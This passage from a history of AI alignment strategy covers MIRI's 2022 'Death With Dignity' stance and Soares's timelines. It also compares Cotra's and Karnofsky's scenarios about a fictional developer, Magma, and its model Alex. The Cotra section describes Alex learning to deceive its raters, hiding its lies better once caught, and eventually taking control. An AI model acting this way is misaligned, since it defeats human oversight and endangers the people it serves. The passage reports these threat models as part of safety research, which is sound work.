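On 1 April 2022 he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". In it he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with more dignity, by which he meant improving its odds of survival even when they are very low. He measured dignity on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds counts equally, so going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%. He was coy about whether the post was an April Fools' joke, but he had used the phrase seriously in the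 chat seven months earlier. That June he set out his technical reasons at length in "AGI Ruin".

Rob Bensinger gave a calmer explanation in May, in the comments under Yudkowsky's document on the six requirements. He said MIRI's research had produced some results, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought progress was too slow to matter before AGI arrived. A few MIRI researchers were continuing with it, while Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped concentrating on it and were spending more time comparing their views with other people's. Bensinger warned that neither of them had checked his account.

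They could reach this conclusion without being certain that AGI was close. In 2021, Soares had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. He said it might be ten or twenty years before some group was on the brink of building it, but that he would not be entitled to complain if it was two. Since there might be so little time, it was unwise to rely on research that could take decades.

Bensinger still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that the field could move to whichever worked best. Few people were already working on alignment, and he thought most of them made their task easier by assuming, for example, that the first very powerful systems would be safe by default. MIRI had described one route in eight steps in 2017, but by 2022 it was asking other people for a new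 one. It was also becoming more open about strategy, partly because it was less sure what the best plan was.

### The developer that researchers assumed in 2022

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra published "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky helped to run. Transformative AI means AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do many kinds of office and scientific work, using people's ratings of its performance.

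She assumed that AI companies would race to build the most powerful models they could and would not pause before those models were able to defeat humanity. She also assumed that Magma would work quite hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. For example, it would try to stop Alex from insulting customers but would not look very hard for signs that Alex was only pretending to cooperate.

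On these assumptions, ordinary training can go badly wrong. The people rating Alex's work sometimes make mistakes, so Alex can get higher ratings by occasionally deceiving them than by always being honest. If Magma punishes the lies it notices, Alex may just learn to tell lies that are harder to notice. Once many copies of Alex are running much of the economy and doing AI research, they may no longer need good ratings and could take control. Cotra was describing what would happen without further precautions, so a company that paused or took stronger ones could avoid this outcome.

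Karnofsky used the same fictional company that August in "How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?" In his version, Magma expects that it could build transformative AI within a year. It then has more than six months but less than two years to reduce the danger before anyone else is likely to deploy a similar system. Its leaders take the danger seriously and must weigh the risk of using their own AI against the risk of waiting while somebody less careful catches up.

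Karnofsky therefore kept much more of the early picture than Cotra did.

| Early assumption | Cotra's company | Karnofsky's company |
|---|---|---|
| The careful project is in front | Dropped | Kept |
| It has a long lead | Dropped, since it races forward whatever its lead | Cut to between six months and two years |
| Its security is strong | Plays no part in the argument | Still needed, to protect the lead |
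| It has enough time to solve alignment | Dropped, because it does not stop to try | Left open |
| Its leaders stay committed to caution | Dropped, apart from everyday safety | Kept |
| The world lets it proceed | Kept | Kept |

Even Karnofsky's upper limit is slightly less than two years, Yudkowsky's minimum for the delay in a long project. Magma would have to finish sooner than that, or use its AI to make the rest of the world safer before it finished. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky also dropped the assumption of careful leaders. The people in its stories test their systems well enough to sell them but hardly prepare for AI that develops dangerous goals of its own.

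Cotra and Karnofsky assumed that Magma would train its AI with existing methods. MIRI had wanted the developers of the first AGI to understand its design from the beginning, whereas Magma's staff would have to find out what their model was like after training it.
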